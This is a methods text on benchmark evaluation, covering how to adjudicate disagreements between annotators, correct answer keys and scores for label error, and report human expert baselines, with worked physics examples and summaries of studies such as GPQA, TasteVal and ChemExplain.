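It also helps to record the reason for each label change, such as a slip, an unclear rule or an open question. Ibrahim and colleagues did not record reasons for their 489 disagreements about Arabic posts, so they could later study which labels had changed but not why. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on cancer patients' records, sorted disagreements by whether they would change a patient's treatment. The physics group could similarly separate disagreements that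 affect the score from those that affect only the error category.

### Who decides

| Method | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | The two annotators talk until they agree | The more senior or more stubborn one wins |
| Third expert | Another expert decides each disputed item | The most doubtful labels all depend on one person |
| Panel | Several experts decide together | It is expensive, and one confident member can sway the rest |
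| Majority vote | Several people label separately and the most common label wins | There may be no majority, or most people may make the same mistake |

Discussion works well for slips such as a misread exponent. In harder cases, nobody can tell afterwards whether the physicist who conceded was persuaded or just tired of arguing.

A third expert who settles disagreements should be free to reject both labels. In the study by Ibrahim's team, the final label matched neither annotator in 80 of the 489 disagreements, or 16 percent. An adjudicator limited to choosing between the two annotators' labels could not have assigned those final labels. Relying on one adjudicator is still a weakness, as in SynthAVE, where a single expert settled the disputed items.

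Majority voting reduces random mistakes but makes an error more likely when most annotators would make it. If three physicists each misjudge 10 percent of the answers independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. But on a hard answer that 60 percent of physicists would misjudge, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time. With more than two labels, there may be no majority. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, three workers all chose different labels on 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher had to choose the final label.

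Some teams combine these methods. For other labels in *SafeTutors*, the two annotators discussed their disagreements first, and a senior researcher decided only if they could not agree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a senior expert decides first. Persistent disagreements go to a larger group, which votes only if discussion fails.

None of these methods deals with the items both annotators agreed on. Ibrahim's team reviewed those too, and changed 120 of 511 labels. Most of the changes were in the residual category, and they changed only about 7 percent of the other agreed labels. One author proposed every final label and another checked it, so the second may have been swayed by the proposal, as the researchers acknowledge.

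### Hiding the source of each label

An adjudicator who knows which label is the existing reference may defend it. To prevent this, the physics group can show the two labels as A and B, in a random order for each answer. If A were always the first physicist, the adjudicator would soon learn that physicist's habits. Having the adjudicator mark the answer before seeing either label is safer still.

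In *TalkTag*, Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech, such as "goed" for "went". On 687 test utterances, the tool's output differed from the human reference 44 times. A reviewer saw each of these utterances with the candidate annotations and rated each annotation correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. The researchers didn't reveal which annotation was the reference until the review was finished.

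The reviewer accepted both annotations in 20 cases and preferred the tool's in 5 more. Two readings are often defensible, since a child who says "he go" may mean "goes" or "went". On the 87 utterances with an error in the reference, the share of acceptable outputs rose from 66.7 to 82.8 percent. The reviewer had no reason to favour either side because the sources were masked, but the score could only rise, as in any recheck limited to disagreements. On new data, the researchers read 2,200 utterances that the tool had left unmarked and found 7 probable missed errors.

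Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, hid the labels altogether. They compared how JEV and GPT-6 judge other models' answers. JEV is a cheap model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. From 990 benchmark items, they took all 163 on which at least one judge contradicted the benchmark's label, and added 20 controls on which both matched it. A team member labelled all 183 without seeing the benchmark's labels, the judges' verdicts or the reason for including an item. Without labels, the controls looked like any other item. The team member could also answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that they could not tell. These answers account for 36 of the final labels.

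Li and colleagues planned to have a second person label the same items, but they used Claude Fable 5.1 instead and recorded this as a departure from their protocol. The model and the team member disagreed on 39 items, and an author chose the final labels for those. Every final label is therefore a human decision, but the author reviewed only the labels that the model disagreed with. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may share mistakes with the judges under study. If the team member made one of those mistakes too, the wrong label would have stayed in the reference.

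The corrections had very different effects on two of the benchmarks:

| Items | JEV before | JEV after | GPT-6 before | GPT-6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 on whether evidence supports an answer (HaluEval) | 87.5% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| 350 on which of two answers is correct (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 78.6% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

On HaluEval, replacing 28 labels reversed the order of the two judges. Both judges had contradicted the original label on 26 of these items, and their verdict matched the adjudicated one on 24 of the 26. On JudgeBench, the large gap between the judges remained, so label errors don't explain it. Adjudication confirmed the original label on 18 of the 20 controls and was inconclusive on the other 2. This only mildly supports the 827 labels that both judges matched, because by the 3-divided-by-*n* rule, up to about 15 percent of them could still be wrong.

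Yeadon and colleagues used masking to combine labels from people and models. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a separate five-round debate. On the 174 solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6 percent and on whether there was an error for 79.3 percent. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4 percent of the time. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

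The lead author's decisions set a label for 42 of the 237 solutions (18 percent), but they did so for 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct final answer and a false step. Disputed items tend to fall in the groups that are hardest to judge, so they can be a modest share of the full set and still be most of a small group. Those 24 solutions mattered most to the study because they were the hardest test of whether models find errors better when they know the official answer. Masking the source of a label could not keep the lead author from knowing that this was the question.

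Yeadon's team reports both figures and repeats one analysis on the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models all picked the false step recorded in the final label. As on the full set, the tested models located the error more often when they had the official answer. The repeat analysis is a good general check on the labels, but it leaves out every label the author had to decide.

### How adjudication can change a detector's score

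Cecil and Freedman (2026) show in *Beyond Majority Vote* how much a score can depend on adjudication. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions, split most of them into short sections, and asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark sections with factual errors. GPT-5 did the same, as an automatic detector. The annotators disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously marked only 6 as containing an error.

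Adjudicators then judged 834 sections, including the 402 disputed ones and 389 in which only the detector had found an error. Medical experts relied on their training, while fact-checkers looked for published evidence. In the table, precision is the share of reported errors that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of errors recorded in the reference that the detector or annotator found.

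| Reference | Detector's precision | Detector's recall | Single annotator's precision | Single annotator's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotators only | 2% | 83% | not applicable | not applicable |
| With medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% | 75% | 20% |

Nearly all the detector's reports look like false alarms before adjudication, but nine in ten look right afterward. After adjudication, a single annotator also appears to miss about four errors in five. The choice between medical experts and fact-checkers changes the detector's recall by 9 points and the annotators' precision by 12 points, but does not affect the detector's precision.

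The 90 percent is probably too high. The detector selected many of the sections for adjudication, so the reference still lacks most errors that both the detector and the annotators missed. The adjudicators judged each section and then read comments from the annotators and the detector, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing but wrong comment could have swayed them. The adjudicators also counted some missing information and bad citations as errors, although the annotators' instructions had not covered these. Part of the change therefore comes from a different definition of error, which a shared codebook would have prevented. The comments can't explain the whole change, because the medical experts reported a major error in 35 percent of their judgements before reading any comments.

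A different adjudicator would often have decided differently. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73 percent of the sections, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.18 on a kappa-like scale. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81 percent of the sections that both had judged, but their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05. Nearly all their labels were "error", so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

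### Correcting, accepting both, marking as uncertain or removing

If the reference label is wrong, the group should correct it and rescore every model, not only the one whose answer led to the correction. Yeadon's team corrected the official answers to 14 of the 79 questions it kept.

If two answers are defensible, the reference can accept both. The team dropped the question about Basquin's law, but it could also fairly have accepted the results for both 10⁶ and 10⁷ cycles. Some datasets keep all the annotators' labels as a distribution, which is one of the methods Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for in their audit.

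If the experts can't decide, the item should stay in the dataset marked "uncertain", like the 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It makes sense to remove an item when no answer could be right. Yeadon's team dropped 11 of its 90 questions, including three set in imaginary universes with rules too loose to determine an answer. *SafeTutors* removed 21 of its 57 items with conflicting judgements because they did not test the intended risk, and kept the other 36 with a flag.

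Removing disputed items can make a test easier, because they tend to be harder than the rest. In the myeloma study, the researchers excluded questions that neither annotator could answer and questions that the adjudicator could not resolve, so the scores apply only to questions that an expert could answer.

Suppose a third physicist adjudicates the 30 disputed answers in Table A, accepts 13, rejects 11 and can't decide on 6. Adding the 90 answers that the first two physicists both accepted gives 103 correct answers. The model's score is 51.5 percent if the 6 uncertain answers are all faulty, 54.5 percent if they are all correct, and 53.1 percent if the group leaves them out. Publishing the range shows readers how much the score depends on the uncertain answers.

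### Correcting a score without relabelling

A group that knows the label error rate, but not which labels are wrong, can still correct a model's score. For a test with *k* options and random label errors, solving the earlier formula for the true accuracy gives

> true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*/(*k* − 1)) / (1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1))

With four options and a 10 percent error rate, a measured accuracy of 81.3 percent becomes 0.78 / 0.867, or 90 percent.

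The corrected score depends heavily on the label error rate. If the group found 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 5.5 to 17.4 percent, and the corrected score from 86 to 98 percent. An assumed rate of 20 percent would give an impossible score of 102 percent.

The formula also fails when a model repeats mistakes in the key. In the earlier example, the model that repeated 60 percent of the expert's errors scored 87 percent. The formula adjusts this to 96.5 percent, although the model's true accuracy is at most 85 percent.

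Medical researchers have similar formulas for evaluating tests against an imperfect reference. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven, all of which require knowing the reference's accuracy. One gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single corrected value, which better reflects the uncertainty when the assumptions are doubtful.

Halil's team had no record of the separate readings, so it had to use such a formula. The software had found 119 of the 201 strokes in the reference, a sensitivity of 59.2 percent, and had flagged only 2 other scans. The team tried nine combinations of assumed error rates for the reference. Six implied negative numbers of scans, and the other three gave a corrected sensitivity of 59.6 to 72.8 percent. The team also drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates from a range it considered plausible, and only 15 of the pairs were possible.

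Halil and colleagues conclude that the reference must have caught more than about 98.3 percent of strokes. This figure is 119 divided by 121. If all 121 flagged scans show strokes, the reference caught 98.3 percent of the strokes that the software flagged. The formula assumes that it did equally well on the strokes the software missed, but a faint stroke is hard for both radiologists and software to see.

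If both missed another 40 strokes, the published counts would be the same, but the reference would have included only 83 percent of strokes. The software's sensitivity would then be about 50 percent, lower than the published figure instead of higher. The two separate readings would not have revealed strokes that everyone missed, but they would have shown how often one radiologist saw a stroke that the other did not, which is much better evidence than an assumed error rate.

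### Latent class models

Latent class models don't need a known error rate. They treat the true label as hidden and estimate the error rates that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs. Two annotators are not enough without further assumptions. Their labels can combine in four ways, which gives three independent counts once the total is fixed, but there are five unknowns: the share of faulty answers, and each annotator's error rate on correct and on faulty answers. With three annotators, there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns.

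If the annotators err independently, and each is equally likely to misjudge a correct and a faulty answer, a short formula is enough:

> (1 − 2*e*₁)² = (1 − 2*d*₁₂)(1 − 2*d*₁₃) / (1 − 2*d*₂₃)

Here *e*₁ is the first annotator's error rate, and *d*₁₂ is the share of items on which the first and second annotators disagree. In the previous section's example, two physicists and a language model marked the same 60 answers. The physicists disagreed on 9, the first physicist and the model on 7, and the second physicist and the model on 10. The formula gives error rates of about 5 percent for the first physicist, 11 percent for the second and 7 percent for the model.

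These estimates depend on the assumption that the annotators err independently. If the first physicist and the model share a misconception, they will agree more often, and the formula will assign the errors to the second physicist, even if only the second physicist is right.

Some latent class models allow for shared errors, but they need assumptions about how the errors are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well but gave different error rates. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right, though they are still useful for deciding whose labels to check first.

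### What to report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compared the public documentation of 635 benchmarks with a standard list of fields. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of them. The minimum for a second reading is short enough to fit in a table. The physics group's might look like this:

| What to report | The physics group's entry |
|---|---|
| Who labelled and who adjudicated | Two physicists labelled and a third adjudicated; none is an author |
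| How many items they read twice | All 200 |
| How the group chose them | No selection, since it included every answer |
| What it hid | From the second physicist: the first marks, the notes and the model's name. From the adjudicator: who gave each mark |
| Agreement before adjudication | 85% (kappa 0.70); both "correct" 90, both "faulty" 80, only the first "faulty" 20, only the second "faulty" 10 |
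| Labels changed | Of the first physicist's marks, 10 went from faulty to correct, 5 from correct to faulty and 6 to uncertain |
| Model's score | 50% before, 51.5% to 54.5% after |

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number, because 15 corrections that all favoured the model would suggest that the adjudicator was lenient or the first physicist was strict. If the group also publishes both frozen sets of labels, readers who would have settled a case differently can recalculate the score.

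## Checking a human baseline that rests on one or a few experts

Correcting the answer key changes people's scores as well as models'. Suppose the 200 answers came from 200 different physics questions, and the group also wants to know how well physicists do on them. Whether the model "beats experts" can depend on who wrote the answer key, which experts took the test and how the group combined their scores.

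### What a wrong answer key does to an expert's score

Suppose the questions are open-ended and the key is wrong on 20 of them, or 10 percent. An independent physicist and a model both lose points on those questions. By the measured-accuracy formula, a physicist who is truly right on 80 percent of the questions scores 72 percent, and a model that is truly right on 95 percent scores 85.5 percent. The model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 13.5.

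If the physicist who wrote the key also supplies the baseline, their answers are the key, so they score 100 percent and even their 20 mistakes count as correct. The model then seems to be 14.5 points behind when it is really 5 points ahead.

| Who took the test | Score on the original key | Score on the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist who wrote the key | 100% | 90% |
| Independent physicist | 72% | 80% |
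| Model | 85.5% | 95% |

Most readers would be suspicious of a baseline of 100 percent, but milder cases are harder to notice, for instance when the examinee trained in the same laboratory as the key's author. If that examinee repeats 10 of the key's 20 mistakes and is right on 80 percent of the other 180 questions, they score 77 percent. Their true accuracy is at most 77 percent, and the model's score is still 9.5 points too low.

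Keeping examinees apart from the people who wrote the test, as *SciPredict* did, removes the most serious part of this problem. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, likewise had two people other than the task authors attempt each task. But independent experts can still make the same mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (average pairwise kappa 0.53), but they were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests.

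If the reference had been another expert's opinion instead of the real result, each expert would have scored about 76 percent, assuming both predictions were about equally common. A model that predicted every result correctly would have scored about 49 percent. Recruiting the examinees separately would not have helped, because nearly everyone in the field seems to hold the same wrong beliefs.

### One expert and experts in general

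Suppose five physicists, none of whom worked on the key, score 62, 70, 75, 81 and 87 percent on the corrected questions. Their average is 75 percent, and a model that scores 79 percent beats three of them. If the group had hired only one of the five, it could have reported anything from a 17-point lead for the model to an 8-point deficit.

More questions would not solve this. With 200 questions, the 95 percent interval around one physicist's score of 75 percent is about ±6 points, but it accounts only for chance in the selection of questions, not in which physicist the group hired. The interval around the average of all five, as an estimate for similar physicists, is about ±12 points.

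Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how much experts' scores vary in *ChemExplain*, a set of multiple-choice questions that show a molecule or reaction and ask which of its features best explains an observed effect. Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions without seeing the papers that the answers came from. They scored between 68.3 and 80.0 percent, with an average of 73.3. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7 percent, above the average chemist but below the best one. The best chemist scored 90 percent on reactions but 70 percent on single molecules, slightly below the group's average of 72.2.

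Much of the variation probably comes from specialisation. One of the eight, a professor of organic and medicinal chemistry, recorded during the test whether each question fell within his field.

| Questions | Professor | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 340 within his field | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| 260 outside his field | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 knows more areas of chemistry but is worse than an expert at judging which feature matters most. That may be right, but the comparison rests on one person, who sorted the questions while answering them. A chemist who finds a question baffling may be quicker to call it outside their field, which would raise their score inside the field and lower it outside. Sorting the questions before anyone answers them and recruiting specialists for each group would be safer. "Expert" can also mean either a chemist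 answering questions from all over chemistry or a specialist answering questions in their own field, and in the table these two baselines differ by about 20 points.

The choice of expert matters just as much when the expert supplies the reference. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compared models' diagnoses with individual doctors' and found that a model's score could change severalfold depending on which doctor was the reference.

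### GPQA: questions chosen because experts answered them correctly

GPQA, released in 2023, was for some time a standard test of whether models had reached expert level in science. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), other experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields scored 65 percent. Skilled people from outside those fields scored 34 percent, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average with full web access.

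The experts' figure rises from 65 to 74 percent after discounting mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe these mistakes as flaws in the questions. If discounting meant leaving out questions that the experts had missed, it must have removed about one in eight. Where the questions really were flawed, this removes a distortion, but models should then get the same allowance on the same questions. Where an expert simply made an error, the adjustment gives people a second chance that models don't get. Comparisons between a model and unaided experts on the full set should therefore start from 65 percent and treat 74 percent as a separate, more generous figure.

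Most later comparisons use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. The experts who checked these questions therefore score 100 percent on Diamond whatever their ability, so their answers can't provide a baseline.

New experts would probably also do better on such a subset than on the full set. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and any expert has a 90 percent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 40 percent chance on each hard one. Experts average 65 percent on the whole test. Two experts who work independently will both be right on about 81 of the easy questions and 16 of the hard ones. On those 97 questions, a new expert will average about 82 percent, because the selection removed most of the hard questions. Selecting questions that non-experts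 miss lowers their scores in the same way, so the gap between experts and non-experts looks wider on the subset than on the full test.

Selection also makes the official answers more reliable, because an answer is less likely to be wrong when two experts reach it without seeing it. Some doubtful answers still get through. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of correct and flawed solutions built partly from Diamond, marks 7 of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable, based on how often new expert reviewers disagreed with the question writers. For several of those 7, one of the original checkers had also expressed doubt. The new reviewers started from the question writers' explanations, so their review was not blind and may have missed other errors.

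*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent on GPQA in December 2024, above the 2023 expert baseline. Anyone who repeats such a comparison should check that both scores come from the same questions. A model's score on Diamond should be compared with the score that new experts reached on Diamond, not with the 65 or 74 percent from the full set.

### Taking the best attempt

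*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. A model or a human expert proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent carries them out. The main measure compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach a given result. The researchers recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline.

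Using the best attempt raises the baseline. In the example with five physicists, a randomly chosen physicist scores 75 percent on average, the better of two scores 81, and the best of three scores 84. A model at 79 percent would beat a single physicist 60 percent of the time, but the better of two only 30 percent of the time. The best-attempt baseline on eight tasks may also not match any one person's performance, since a different person can be best on each task.

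Jaffe and Sherburn average six model runs per task. Comparing this average with the best human attempt works against the model, which makes their main result more convincing. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best experts, with a ratio of 2.30 and a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, and it probably leaves out the uncertainty about which experts took part, because one attempt represents people on each task. The experts also had good conditions, with 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the relevant field beforehand, although they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

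Faulty labels are less of a risk for TasteVal than for the physics test, because a program scores each result on held-out data. But TasteVal's baseline depends on the number of attempts, so a ratio measured against the best of two experts isn't comparable with one measured against the best of ten.

*AppSci-Bench* instead reports its two human attempts per task separately. The AI agent trailed the stronger attempt on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either attempt. If the paper had reported only the best attempt, readers could not have distinguished those three tasks from ones where the agent fell between the two people. The participants could also use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so the baseline reflects people working with AI. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether to automate a job, but it doesn't measure unaided human performance.

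### Pooling several experts

Combining experts' answers usually raises a baseline too, but the size of the rise can be misleading. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking automatic explanations of what happens inside a language model. The model's internal activity was split into 16,384 patterns, and other models described each one in words. Three experts sorted the patterns into five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy". Each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 patterns by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices labelled the rest.

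The researchers scored the results on 233 patterns that at least one expert had labelled by hand. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

Each single-expert score mixes the expert's own labels with the classifier's, so it understates how far the experts outperform the automatic method. The experts' hand labels alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Using 0.40 as the skill of a human expert would therefore set the baseline far too low. Pooling the three experts' labels helped mainly because more of the 233 patterns then had a hand label from at least one expert. These hand labels replaced 259 classifier labels across the three experts' sets, for a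 net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting changed only 21 labels, for a net gain of 9.

To create the reference in this study, one of the authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the 233 patterns independently and without seeing the experts' labels. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels. No expert could gain points by having helped to write the reference. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference reflects the author's interpretation of the categories, so an expert who read a definition differently lost points without necessarily being wrong.

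Pooling the reference also affects the comparison. Suppose three physicists and a model each misjudge 10 percent of right-or-wrong marks, independently of one another. They are equally good, but their agreement depends on what the group compares:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One physicist with another | 82% |
| Model with one physicist | 82% |
| Model with the majority of the three | 88% |
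| One physicist with a majority that includes them | 91% |

The model looks better than the physicists when the first and third rows are compared, but worse when the third and fourth are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in real labels, where models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. Its main analysis therefore compares both people and models with individual coders.

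### How often papers document a baseline

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One paper reported a time limit for its participants, and one reported the screen resolution. Human baselines seem to be rarer for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

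Missing details like these can change the result. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions from ten image benchmarks under different conditions. In the main online study, people were right 66.9 percent of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then the question, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and 6 in the second. These participants were not experts, but an expert who has ten minutes per question and no reference books is at a similar disadvantage.

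The published human score on V\*, one of these benchmarks, is 98.95 percent. The new participants scored at most 60.6 percent on a sample of its questions, even though they chose between only two options. Much of the difference may be because they could not zoom in, and V\* questions are about small details in large images. The original paper gives too little detail about how people took the test to confirm this.

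STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, would fill most of these gaps. It asks developers to disclose:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's;
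- how much time they had and used, what resources they could use, and what incentive they had to do well.

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. STREAM's baseline criteria don't cover whether the participants helped to write the questions or the key, so a physics group that follows the standard should report that too.

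Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three developers' reports. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. This comparison is much more informative for judging risk than one between a new model and an old one. But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option while the model had to pick only one, so part of any lead on that test may come from the easier format.

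### Measuring and rescoring a baseline

The physics group should first decide whom the baseline represents, such as physicists with a PhD answering questions in their own specialty. It should sort the questions by specialty before the test and recruit people who had no part in writing the questions, the key or the codebook. It should also record the tools and time that the physicists and the model each have.

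Paying several experts to answer a sample of the questions is usually a better use of money than paying one to answer all of them. If one physicist would need 50 hours to answer 200 questions, five physicists could each answer the same random 40 in a combined 50 hours. Each score would be less precise, but the scores would show how much the physicists differ. Evaluators should compare them with the model's score on those 40 questions, since the sample may be easier or harder than the rest.

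The group should score each physicist against labels made without that physicist. If the physicists' test answers also help form the reference labels, the group has to leave out one physicist at a time, build the reference from the others, and score both the omitted physicist and the model against it.

Independent examinees who haven't seen the key also provide a blind check of it. In the chemistry study, the official answer got the most votes on 99.7 percent of the 600 questions, which is good evidence that few of the official answers had errors the chemists could notice. When several physicists independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the question should go to adjudication. Rechecking only disagreements would introduce bias, so the group should also send adjudicators the questions the model missed and a random sample of those on which everyone matched the key.

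After correcting the key, the group has to rescore everyone, because the corrections won't affect everyone equally. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that one reward model, a model that grades other models' responses, matched 78 percent of the wrong labels he detected, while its peers matched 38 percent. Correcting those labels would lower that model's score far more than its peers' scores, just as correcting the physics key lowers its author's score by 10 points and raises the independent physicist's by 8.

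The published baseline should include every physicist's score. In the earlier example, the group could write: "Five physicists who had no part in writing the test scored 62, 70, 75, 81 and 87 percent on the corrected key. The model scored 79 percent, above three of them and below two." If the group tested only one physicist, it should write that one physicist scored 75 percent and avoid calling this expert performance.
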